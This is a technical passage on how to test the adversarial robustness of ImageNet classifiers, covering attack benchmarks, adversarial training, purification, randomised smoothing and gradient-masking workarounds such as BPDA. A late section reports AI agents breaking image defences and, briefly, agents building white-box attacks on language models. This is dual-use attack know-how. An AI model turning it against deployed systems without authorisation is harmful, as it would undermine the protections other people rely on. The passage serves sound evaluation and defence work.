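Testing all 50,000 validation images avoids doubt about how the tester chose them, but it takes a lot of computation. For its ImageNet ranking, RobustBench uses 5,000 randomly chosen images and publishes their IDs. Its standard test, AutoAttack, took 1.6 hours on one graphics processor for a small defended network, so the full set would take about 16 hours. An undefended Inception v3 should need much less computation per image than a defended model of the same size, because AutoAttack stops on an image as soon as it finds an adversarial example.

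A random sample adds sampling error. If the measured accuracy is p and the sample has n images, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 50% accuracy, where the margin is widest, this gives:

| Images | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points |
| 50,000 | ±0.4 points |

The last row applies if the tester treats the validation set itself as a sample of all the photographs the model might meet.

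Repeating the attack with new random seeds doesn't reveal the error that comes from testing on a sample of images. When Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack four times on the small ImageNet network, its robust accuracy averaged 25.31%, with a standard deviation of 0.01 points. All four runs used the same 5,000 images, so the standard deviation leaves out the margin of error from choosing those images, which is about 1.2 points. The software version had a larger effect than the seed, changing accuracy on unaltered images by up to 0.16 points.

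Two models tested on the same images can be compared more precisely than their separate margins of error suggest. Suppose both score about 50% on 1,000 images. The first is right on 30 images that the second gets wrong, and the second is right on 10 that the first gets wrong. The difference is 2 points, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so it is probably real. With a separate sample of 1,000 images for each model, the margin would have been about 4.4 points.

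Many transfer studies use only images that every model in the study classifies correctly. Otherwise, ordinary errors can be counted as successful attacks, as probably happened in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. But this rule also removes the harder images, and the selection depends on which models are in the study. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) applied the rule to seven models, from AlexNet to two vision transformers. Only 19,025 validation images, or 38%, qualified. The results therefore don't cover the other 62%, and adding one weak model would shrink the pool further.

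The images that pass also vary in how hard they are to attack. About half of the 19,025 changed label on at least one model after the researchers added ordinary noise or changed the contrast, and adversarial examples made from these fragile images transferred far more often. The noise could be as strong as 38/255, so fewer images would be fragile at the usual budgets. Transfer success differed by up to 12.5 points between random draws of 1,000 images from the pool. That is an extreme case, since two such draws usually differ by no more than about 4.4 points. Still, a researcher who tried several samples and kept the most favourable could make an attack look much better than it is. Researchers can prevent this by choosing the images before the attack and publishing the list.

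### Errors that hardly matter

An untargeted attack counts as a success if the classifier gives any wrong label, even a similar one, such as Doberman for a German shepherd. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) measured how often such near misses occur, using 19,025 images and seven models. The study collected 289,244 adversarial examples that had fooled a model other than the one they were made on. In 71.1% of cases, the wrong label was already among the fooled model's top five predictions for the unaltered photograph.

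ImageNet's class hierarchy was also used to check whether the wrong label belonged to the same group of animals as the correct one. The last column gives the share of wrong labels expected to fall in the same group if each were picked at random from the other 999 classes.

| Group | Classes in the group | Wrong label in the same group | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
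| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Reptiles | 36 | 62.8% | 3.5% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |

The size of the canine group therefore explains only a small part of its 84.6%. The result is more striking because the attacks had aimed at randomly chosen classes on the surrogate, yet the target models mostly predicted a neighbouring class instead.

These percentages may not apply to a white-box attack on Inception v3, which wasn't one of the seven models. The study covered only transferred examples, with perturbations of up to 38/255. For each image, the researchers also kept the smallest perturbation that worked, which probably favours nearby classes. Related-class errors were less common for man-made objects than for living things.

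How much such an error matters depends on the use. ImageNet has separate classes for "rifle" and "assault rifle", and a filter that blocks both will still block the image if an attack turns one into the other. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) recommend that an ImageNet attack should be shown to produce a chosen label and a defence should be shown to resist untargeted attacks, which is the harder task for each. They followed this rule when they attacked ImageNet defences, using Inception v3 and a random target class for each of 1,000 images.

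A random target can be closely related to the correct class, although on ImageNet this is unlikely for most images. A tester with only untargeted results can make them more informative by also reporting the share of errors that fall outside the correct label's group.

### Accuracy at every budget

Robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255 is one point on a curve that starts at the clean accuracy, where the budget is zero, and falls as the budget grows. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the plot until accuracy reaches zero.

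One run of a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget. Suppose the attack finds that five images need changes of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 9 steps on the 0 to 255 scale to be misclassified. The model already gets the first image wrong, so clean accuracy is 80%. At a budget of 4/255, only the last two images are still classified correctly, so robust accuracy is 40%, and at 9/255 it is zero. With a fixed-budget attack such as PGD, the tester has to repeat the attack at several budgets, or search for the smallest budget that works on each image by repeatedly halving the range.

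The median perturbation size is the budget at which half the images have the wrong label, here 2/255. It is less sensitive to outliers than the mean. If the hardest image needed 90 steps instead of 9, the mean would rise from 3.4 to 19.6 and the median would stay the same. But the median also depends on which images are counted, and it rises from 2 to 3.5 without the image that the model already gets wrong. Carlini and Wagner point out that for a classifier with 80% accuracy, an attack that can use any wrong label needs no change on 20% of images. A paper that reports a median or mean should say whether those zero-size perturbations are included.

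Testing at a single budget can also rank models in the wrong order. In the 2019 benchmark, which of two defences looked more robust could depend on the budget or the number of attack steps. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked ten defended ImageNet models with AutoAttack at a range of L-infinity budgets, and every model moved by at least two places. One model beat another by 53.9% to 45.2% at 4/255 but fell behind it at larger budgets. This was the only pair they saw change places above 4/255, so most of the changes in rank probably happened at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy matters more.

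The choice of norm can matter even more. Two of the ten models had similar robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, at 45.2% and 46.0%. At an L2 budget of 3, they scored 6.5% and 27.5%. With 1,000 test images, sampling error could easily explain the first gap but not the second.

Some researchers reduce the curve to one number by measuring the area under it. For a fixed model, a smaller area means a stronger attack, and AttackBench's optimality score builds on this. As Cinà and colleagues note, the area also depends on clean accuracy, so it isn't a fair way to compare models with different clean accuracy. Scionis and colleagues still rank defences by area, dividing each model's area by that of a hypothetical model that is as robust on each image as the best real model for that image. This avoids choosing a budget, but the score depends on which other models are in the comparison,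 and a model that does well only at irrelevant budgets can still score highly. If the threat model specifies a budget, the accuracy at that budget is more useful than the area, and the curve shows whether a slightly different budget would change the conclusion.

### The worst case over several attacks

Different attacks often fail on different images, so a tester who runs several should combine the results image by image. Suppose a model classifies three unaltered images correctly, and a tester runs two attacks on each:

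| Image | After attack A | After attack B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| 2 | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Robust accuracy | 66.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Each attack alone leaves the model with two correct answers out of three. But an attacker who can run both can fool it on two images, so its robust accuracy is at most 33.3%. Averaging the attacks, or reporting only the stronger one, would give twice that. In the notation of Carlini and colleagues, the right quantity is

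mean over images x of ( min over attacks a of f(a(x)) )

where f is 1 if the model is still right and 0 if it is wrong. Scoring every model this way also avoids unhelpful conclusions such as "model 1 resists attack A better, but model 2 resists attack B better".

AutoAttack automates this calculation. It runs four attacks in a fixed order, with settings that the tester doesn't have to tune:

| Attack | What it does | Effort per image |
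|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Moves away from the correct label | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss | Aims at nine wrong labels in turn | 100 steps for each label |
| FAB, targeted | Looks for the smallest perturbation towards each of nine wrong labels | 100 steps for each label |
| Square Attack | Searches at random, using only the model's scores | Up to 5,000 queries |

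The nine labels are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered image. For a target t, the second attack maximises

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

where z₍₄₎ is the fourth-largest logit. The ordinary DLR loss has only z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ underneath. If the target were the third-ranked class and the correct class ranked first, the top and bottom would be equal. The loss would then be stuck at −1, with no slope to follow.

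Each attack runs only on the images where the previous attacks failed. The order affects the amount of computation but, apart from random variation, not the final score. Scionis and colleagues counted about 200 forward and backward passes per image on models with almost no robust accuracy, and more than 7,000 on some of the most robust models.

Croce and Hein published the robust accuracy left by each attack alone and by all four together. These are three of the defended models they tested:

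| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Defence's own paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Engstrom and others | 31.0% | 27.7% | 28.4% | 46.8% | 27.6% | 33.38% |
| CIFAR-10, Wang and Zhang | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Xiao and others | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

Combining the attacks fooled the ImageNet model on only one more image out of 1,000 than the best single attack did. Carlini and colleagues say that the strongest attack alone often comes very close to the worst case. The main benefit of using several attacks is protection against one of them failing badly. FAB didn't fool the model in the last row on any images, leaving it at its clean accuracy of 79.28%, while the Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced its accuracy to 20.44%.

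An attack that uses only the model's output scores shouldn't find many adversarial examples that gradient attacks missed. AutoAttack therefore prints a warning if the Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the other three attacks. When the model in the last row triggered this warning, Croce and colleagues ran the Square Attack 30 times instead of once, and the model's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. RobustBench marks such entries as potentially unreliable. If another attack reduces a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, RobustBench also lists the lower figure, in a column for the best known robust accuracy.

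*VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness, but notes that it covers only robust models. Someone testing an ordinary Inception v3 would have to run AutoAttack themselves.

AutoAttack's score doesn't show how far it is from a model's accuracy under the worst possible attack. Scionis and colleagues looked for adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses by combining minimum-norm attacks, with up to 12,000 passes per image. On 13 defended models that they hadn't used to choose the combination, it lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack at the standard L2 budgets. The largest L2 gap was on an ImageNet model, which kept 20.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination. At the standard L-infinity budgets, AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by an average of 0.2 points more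 than the combination. AutoAttack's L-infinity scores are therefore harder to improve on with attacks of this kind than its L2 scores.

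## Defences, and how to test them

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every model, so it can overestimate the robustness of a defence that happens to interfere with those attacks. A proper test also needs an adaptive attack, which the tester designs after studying the defence. Many defences have done well in their developers' own tests and then failed against adaptive attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

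Adversarial training has held up best, although the first versions for Inception v3 did not.

### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training replaces each image's loss with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(x + δ, y; θ) ]

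Here E is the average over the training images x and their labels y, and J is the loss of a network with weights θ. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, while the defender solves the outer minimisation.

Suppose one set of weights gives an image a loss of 0.05, which an attack can raise to 6, and another set gives it a loss of 0.4, which no allowed perturbation can raise above 1. On this image, adversarial training favours the second set, although ordinary training would favour the first. This suggests why adversarially trained models usually lose some accuracy on unaltered images.

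Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with an attack. At each training step, they attack a batch of images using the current weights, then adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Training with a ten-step gradient attack takes roughly eleven times as much computation, so early work on ImageNet used single-step attacks.

### Single-step training on Inception v3

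Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 this way in 2016, using 50 machines. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with adversarial versions and gave these a weight of λ = 0.3:

Loss = (Σ J over clean images + λ · Σ J over adversarial images) / (16 + 16λ)

The adversarial images therefore had about 23% of the total weight. Each one got its own random budget of up to 16/255, because networks trained with a single fixed budget became robust only at that budget. The attack took one step towards the least likely class.

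These are the top-1 accuracies with and without adversarial training:

| Attack | Training | No attack | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | Ordinary | 78.4% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| | Adversarial | 77.6% | 74.0% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class | Ordinary | 78.3% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| | Adversarial | 77.4% | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative method | Ordinary | 78.3% | 28.1% | 25.9% |
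| | Adversarial | 77.4% | 25.2% | 23.2% |

The defence looks excellent against the single-step attack and lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. It does almost nothing against the iterative attacks, and in the basic iterative test the defended model does slightly worse than the undefended one. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but saw no benefit and suspected that they needed a much larger model.

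Another problem appeared when researchers trained and tested a model with the fast gradient sign method, which uses the correct label. The attack seemed to improve the model's accuracy, from 76.6% on unaltered images to 87.0% on images attacked at 16/255.

Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. The perturbation is a simple function of the gradient for the correct label, so its pattern contains clues to that label, and the network learned to recognise them. When they used the least likely class for both training and testing, accuracy was 77.3% on unaltered images and 72.0% at 16/255. Label leaking also disappeared with iterative attacks, probably because their perturbations are more varied. For single-step tests, they recommend using the model's predicted label instead of the correct one.

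### Why it failed, and ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues explain the failure in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). Training can lower the loss on single-step examples either by making the network robust or by bending the loss surface so sharply around each image that a single step along the gradient no longer fools the network.

Measurements on the adversarially trained Inception v3 suggest that its loss surface is sharply curved. The single-step attack reached only 7% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, compared with 19% on an ordinary Inception v3. The adversarially trained model's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary model's, so they hadn't vanished, but they were a poor guide to where the loss was high.

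A small change to the attack got around most of this. It first moves every value by half the budget in a random direction, then uses the other half for an ordinary single step from there. These are the error rates on 10,000 images with a budget of 16/256:

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then single step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
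| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The plain single step caused few new errors on the adversarially trained model, since both models already get 22.0% of unaltered images wrong. Starting with a random step worked better on that model than starting with a gradient step, so its gradients were less useful for the attack's first step than random directions.

An attacker without the model's weights could also do better than one who had them. The adversarially trained model had an error rate of 36.3% on single-step examples made on Inception v4, compared with 26.6% on white-box examples from the same attack. Kurakin and colleagues had expected the model to be fairly safe from transfer attacks, because the iterative attacks that defeated it transferred poorly.

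Ensemble adversarial training takes some of its adversarial examples from other networks with fixed weights, so the network being trained can't weaken those attacks by changing its own gradients. For ens3, the fixed networks were an ordinary Inception v3 and a ResNet-50, and ens4 added Inception-ResNet v2. The network being trained was also a source, making three for ens3 and four for ens4. For each batch, the software picked one source at random and used it to replace half the images with adversarial versions.

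The last column below gives the error rate for the strongest of 20 transfer attacks, all made on networks that had played no part in training:

| Inception v3 model | Unaltered images | White-box single step | Strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| adv | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| ens3 | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| ens4 | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

Ensemble adversarial training clearly helped against transfer attacks, but adding a fourth source of adversarial examples gave almost no further protection against them. It also made the white-box result much worse, which Tramèr and colleagues attribute to the four-source model, ens4, being trained on fewer adversarial examples generated from itself.

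An Inception-ResNet v2 trained in the same way came first in an early round of the 2017 competition, with 95.3% accuracy across the submitted attacks. The images were easy, as the network scored 97.9% on them without an attack, and attackers didn't yet have its weights. Most of the top defences in the final built on this network after its release. One of them, which added random changes to the image, kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack, while the overall winner's accuracy fell as low as 11.8%.

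### Don't call these checkpoints robust

Tramèr and colleagues state that models trained with ensemble adversarial training aren't robust to white-box iterative attacks or to the attack with a random first step, and have error rates similar to those of the adv model. By that comparison, a white-box attack from 2016 should leave ens3 and ens4 with only a few percent accuracy at 16/255. Their resistance to transfer attacks has also weakened, since later methods such as the momentum attack fooled ens4 more often than the attacks in the table above.

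The term "adversarially trained" can be confusing because it now usually refers to models trained on many-step attacks. timm's *Model card for inception_v3.tf_adv_in1k* uses it for the adv checkpoint without mentioning single-step training, and the page lists 22,346 downloads in a month. A paper that uses adv, ens3 or ens4 should describe them as trained against single-step attacks, and shouldn't use them as the defended models in a white-box test.

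### Cleaning the image first

Some defences process the image before it enters the network, so the classifier doesn't need to be retrained. The simplest examples are JPEG compression and resizing, which, as described earlier, can also ruin an attack by accident.

Guo and colleagues proposed a set of such defences for ImageNet in a 2018 paper. They tested JPEG compression, cropping and reducing the number of colour levels. They also tried dropping random pixels and filling the gaps smoothly, and rebuilding the picture from small patches of clean photographs. Their best defences kept top-1 accuracy above 60% under the strongest attack they used. Cihang Xie's team defended classifiers with random resizing and padding, which the input-diversity attack later used.

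Purification uses a generative model, which has learned what realistic pictures look like, to replace the input with a similar but cleaner image. Most recent purifiers use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures. The purifier works as follows:

1. Add random noise to the image, strong enough to drown the perturbation.
2. Run the diffusion model repeatedly, removing a little noise each time.
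3. Pass the restored image to the classifier.

Adding too little noise leaves part of the perturbation in the image. If too much is added, the diffusion model has to replace lost details and may turn one breed of dog into another.

All of these defences can stop an attacker who doesn't know about them. An attacker who does know has to find a way to compute gradients through the processing, which may involve rounding, randomness or a long series of denoising steps. Early testers often gave up at that point.

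### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is different because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. The software makes many copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The noise in each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Suppose the classifier gives the winning label to a share p of noisy copies, and p is above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no perturbation with an L2 length below R can change the result, where

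R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. If σ is 0.5 and p is 90%, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and R is 0.64, both lengths being on the 0 to 1 scale.

The proof relies on overlap. A perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by a distance ‖δ‖₂. If that distance is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely coincide, so most of the votes must stay the same. In the worst case, the winning share falls to

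Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ )

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 can lower the share from 90% to 75% at worst, and lowering it to 50% takes a length of 0.64.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the software uses a lower bound estimated from a sample. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the bound at 99.9% confidence is about 99.993%. That caps R at 3.8σ, or 1.9 in this example, and the sampling takes 100,000 forward passes for one image.

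These radii are small for an image the size of Inception v3's input. A perturbation of length 0.64, spread evenly over 268,203 values, changes each by about a third of a step on the 0 to 255 scale. A perturbation that changes every value by 4/255 has a length of 8.1, far outside the guarantee. Raising σ would enlarge the radius if p stayed the same, but a σ of 0.5 is already about 127 steps on that scale. An ordinary checkpoint would probably classify such noisy images poorly, so developers train the classifier on noisy images first.

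The guarantee holds against every attack within the radius, including those not yet invented, but it ensures only that the label won't change, and that label may be wrong. A tester should therefore report certified accuracy, the share of images that get the correct label and have a radius at least as large as the budget.

### Defences that only spoil the gradient

Gradient attacks fail if the gradient is missing or misleading, even when adversarial examples are plentiful. Athalye and colleagues (2018) describe three ways a defence can cause this. A step such as rounding may have no useful gradient. Randomness may make the gradient from one run a poor guide to the next. A very long computation may make the gradient shrink to nothing or grow out of control.

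They re-tested nine defences that one machine-learning conference, ICLR, had accepted that year. Each had claimed to withstand white-box attacks and none came with a proof. These are the accuracies left, using budgets that the defences' own papers had considered:

| Defence | Images | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a string of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
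| Guo and colleagues' input transformations | ImageNet | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0% |
| Random removal of values inside the network | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| A detector based on distances between neighbouring inputs | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| PixelDefend, an early purifier | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN, another purifier | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
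| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

Seven of the nine defences relied on spoiled gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six of those as completely defeated and Defense-GAN as partly defeated, since their attack on it worked 45% of the time. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the new attacks did not disprove their developers' claims. Including the neighbour-distance detector is slightly unfair, because its developers hadn't proposed it as a full defence.

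Thermometer encoding shows that a defence can seem to help while making a classifier less robust. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack, but only 67% on examples transferred from another model, which suggested that the white-box attack was weak. Athalye and colleagues used a better attack to reduce accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

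### How to get a useful gradient back

If a defence includes a step with no useful slope, the attacker can run that step normally in the forward pass and use a differentiable stand-in for it in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Many preprocessing steps g barely change the picture, so the simplest stand-in treats g as if it did nothing:

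∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, computed at the point g(x)

For example, a defence might round each colour value to one of 16 levels, spaced 17 apart, so that 100 becomes 102. Raising the original value to 101 still gives 102, so the true slope is zero and an ordinary attack stalls. With the stand-in, the attacker uses the slope of the network's loss at 102 instead. If that slope is positive, the attack raises the original value from 100, and once it passes 110.5 the rounded value jumps to 119.

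The gradient is only approximate, so the attack may need more steps. The stand-in should be used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass, the attack became much weaker or stopped working, because it was then targeting a different model.

To attack a defence that uses randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over several runs, a method called expectation over transformation. Ten runs per step were enough against the defence that randomly removes values inside the network. Its original tests used one gradient step and one random draw.

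When a defence runs a long computation, the attacker can sometimes search over a different variable. For example, if a purifier always returns images from a certain family, the attacker can search that family for an adversarial example that the purifier will leave unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues tested both ImageNet defences on Inception v3. To attack Guo and colleagues' image transformations, they averaged gradients over the random ones and used a differentiable approximation for those without a useful gradient. The attack produced the chosen target label every time, even at the smallest perturbation limit Guo and colleagues had considered.

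Xie's team tested random resizing against an attack that used a small, fixed set of resizing patterns. The attack reduced accuracy to 32.8% on images that Inception v3 had originally classified correctly. The team called an attack over many more patterns computationally impossible, but a later attack that averaged over fresh random patterns at each step reduced accuracy to 0.0% with a budget of 0.031. This later attack counted as successful on an image only if the image fooled the model in all ten random trials.

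### Checks that expose a weak test

The checks described for ordinary attacks, such as removing the limit on the perturbation and running the automatic tests in *Indicators of Attack Failure* by Pintor and colleagues, apply here too. For a defended model, these results should also make a tester suspicious:

- A transfer or query attack beats the white-box attack. This happened with the single-step Inception v3 and with thermometer encoding.
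- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
- Accuracy is higher under attack than without it, which suggests label leaking.
- A random first step makes a single-step attack much stronger.

None of these checks proves that a defence works. Athalye and colleagues warn that they may not detect every case of spoiled gradients.

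If a defence is added to an adversarially trained model, the tester should also attack that model without the defence. Adding PixelDefend to such a model made it no more robust, and adding thermometer encoding made it less robust. Testers would have missed both results if they had compared the combined model only with an undefended one.

Before adaptive testing begins, the developer should finish the defence, publish its code and weights, and state a testable claim, such as 60% accuracy on a named set of images at 4/255 with full white-box access. If the developer then changes the defence in response to an attack, the adaptive testing has to start again. Slowing an attack, so that an adversarial example takes ten seconds to find instead of one, doesn't make the model more robust.

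*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack as a popular response to the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues. But Carlini and colleagues also recommended adaptive attacks, which AutoAttack can't provide because its settings are fixed.

### Where the standings are now

RobustBench mostly avoids the problem by restricting which models it ranks. According to its documentation, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, models should have no randomness in their predictions and no optimisation loop. The stated reason is that defences outside these limits often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, except for defences with proofs of robustness, such as randomised smoothing. The ranking is therefore useful for comparing adversarially trained models but not purifiers.

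*VanillaBench* lists 62.12% as the best robust accuracy on ImageNet from RobustBench in July 2026, at a budget of 4/255. The model, a large Swin transformer with an operation called MeanSparse added after adversarial training, has a clean accuracy of 78.80%. An ordinary Inception v3 has about the same clean accuracy, but its accuracy drops to a few per cent at this budget.

The most recent ImageNet entries in that comparison date from 2024. On clean images, the 30 models were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary models with the same architecture, and only one was more accurate, by a small margin.

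The top figure may be slightly too high. On CIFAR-10, a MeanSparse model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack that used BPDA reduced this to 73.10%, which RobustBench lists as the model's best known robust accuracy. That moved it below a model with 73.71%. A similar drop on ImageNet would leave about 60%.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give results for four strong ImageNet models without MeanSparse. All four come from adversarial training with three-step PGD at 4/255, and these are their accuracies on 1,000 validation images:

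| Model | Parameters | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

With 1,000 images, the margin of error is about 3 points, so the plain Swin-L's 62.3% is indistinguishable from the top RobustBench score of 62.12%. The table also fits the suspicion from 2016 that larger models would help. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the three larger models were also trained longer and with stronger image augmentation. Even the ResNet-101, which has less than twice as many weights as Inception v3, reaches 42.2% accuracy. Inception v3 with single-step training reached 7.5% at the same budget, under a much weaker attack.

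A model that is robust within a norm limit doesn't necessarily classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 pictures on which two of the four models confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The majority view of the other participants predicted people's choices about 86% of the time. Each model matched them about half the time, but the average had to be 50% because exactly one of the two disagreeing models can match any given answer. A better test is to compare people's choices with those of 17 other robust models that weren't used to generate the pictures. These models matched people 67.3% of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time.

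The robustness of diffusion purification is less settled. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports that attacks designed for the defence have lowered its published robustness figures. It also tests several defences on pictures of web-shop pages shown to AI agents. When the attacker didn't know about the defence, accuracy under attack was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. An adaptive attack, which used BPDA for the JPEG step and averaged over two noise draws, reduced these to 8.3% and 12.1%. The samples were small, but the drops were far larger than the uncertainty.

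The same test also covered purifiers that estimate, for each picture, where to clean and how much noise to add. On the web-shop pages, these estimates added no robustness, and all of it came from the overall noise level. A published robust accuracy for a diffusion purifier is reliable only if the testers computed gradients through the whole denoising process, averaged over its randomness, and ran the attack until more effort stopped helping.

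### How much of this can AI agents do?

Adaptive attacks take expert time, so researchers have tried handing the work to AI agents, which are language models that can read files and run code. *AutoAdvExBench* tests such agents on 75 implementations of image defences. Of these, 51 come from real research code and 24 from a course whose teachers rewrote known defences to make them easy to analyse.

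The agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and has to return altered images. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy. The agent in the first version of the benchmark worked through four stages. Here is how many of the 51 research defences Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at real code, got through each stage:

| Stage | Defences |
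|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a useful single-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a successful many-step attack | 11 |

The agents failed most often before any attack began, while trying to get the research code to work in the required form. They broke none of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, mostly because they kept calling functions that don't exist in that version. Google's original code for adv, ens3 and ens4 also needs TensorFlow 1. When a defence interfered with the gradients, the agents never found the right fix, which is the part of the job that most needs an expert.

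The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports better results. Several agents together broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the course exercises, while Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. The lower success rates on research defences are a warning against judging agents on tidy exercises.

These percentages are hard to interpret as a measure of skill. The threshold is lenient, since a defence that drops from 80% to 39% counts as broken even if an expert could reach zero. But a perfect agent might not score 100%, because good adversarial training can keep more than half of a model's clean accuracy at these budgets. The models are more than a year old, and agents have become much better at working with code since then, so the best agents today would probably score above 37%.

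*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) gave agents a written specification for a security audit of models that make predictions from patient data. The agents had to write the code for all four attacks themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 succeeded in all 18 of their runs, at a total cost of $12 and $8 respectively. This is good evidence that agents can carry out a prescribed test, but the specification listed the attacks to use, so the agents never had to work out why a defence resisted an attack.

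*Claudini* (2026) comes closer to that. Its agents developed white-box attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods, mainly by recombining ideas from those methods. No comparable result is available for image defences, though much of adapting an attack is also recombining known parts, such as a different loss, a stand-in gradient and more averaging.

A tester who uses an agent can easily check a success by running the altered images through the original model and measuring the perturbations. A failure needs more care, because the agent's log may show that it never got a useful gradient, in which case it has hardly tested the defence.

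## Choosing and checking attack software

Most testers take their attacks from a software library instead of writing their own, and the same attack can work much better in one library than in another. If Inception v3 looks robust, the cause may be the library's code or its default settings.

### The main libraries

This is how seven widely used libraries stood in 2026. A dash marks a library without a confirmed release date.

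| Library | Frameworks | Last release | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | PyTorch, TensorFlow 2, JAX | 4.0.0, July 2021 | Inactive |
| Foolbox | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | 3.3.4, March 2024 | No newer release by June |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras, scikit-learn and others | 1.20.1, July 2025 | No code changes by early June |
| Torchattacks | PyTorch | – | Unclear |
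| AdvLib | PyTorch | 0.2.2, October 2024 | Unclear, but the code changed in August 2025 |
| AutoAttack | PyTorch, TensorFlow | – | Unclear |
| TransferAttack, a collection of transfer attacks | PyTorch | – | Unclear |

Snyk's *cleverhans* gives the date of the last CleverHans release, and Ecosyste.ms' *CleverHans* shows no code changes for almost two years. PyPI's *recent updates for foolbox* gives the Foolbox release date, and Ecosyste.ms still listed that version as the latest in June 2026. For ART, pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* gives the release date, and OpenTrain dates the last code change to 12 December 2025.

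An attack with old code can still work, but a new version of PyTorch may break the code, and known faults remain. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists a critical security flaw in ART versions up to 1.20.1. One ART component loads weights files unsafely, so a malicious file could run code on the tester's computer.

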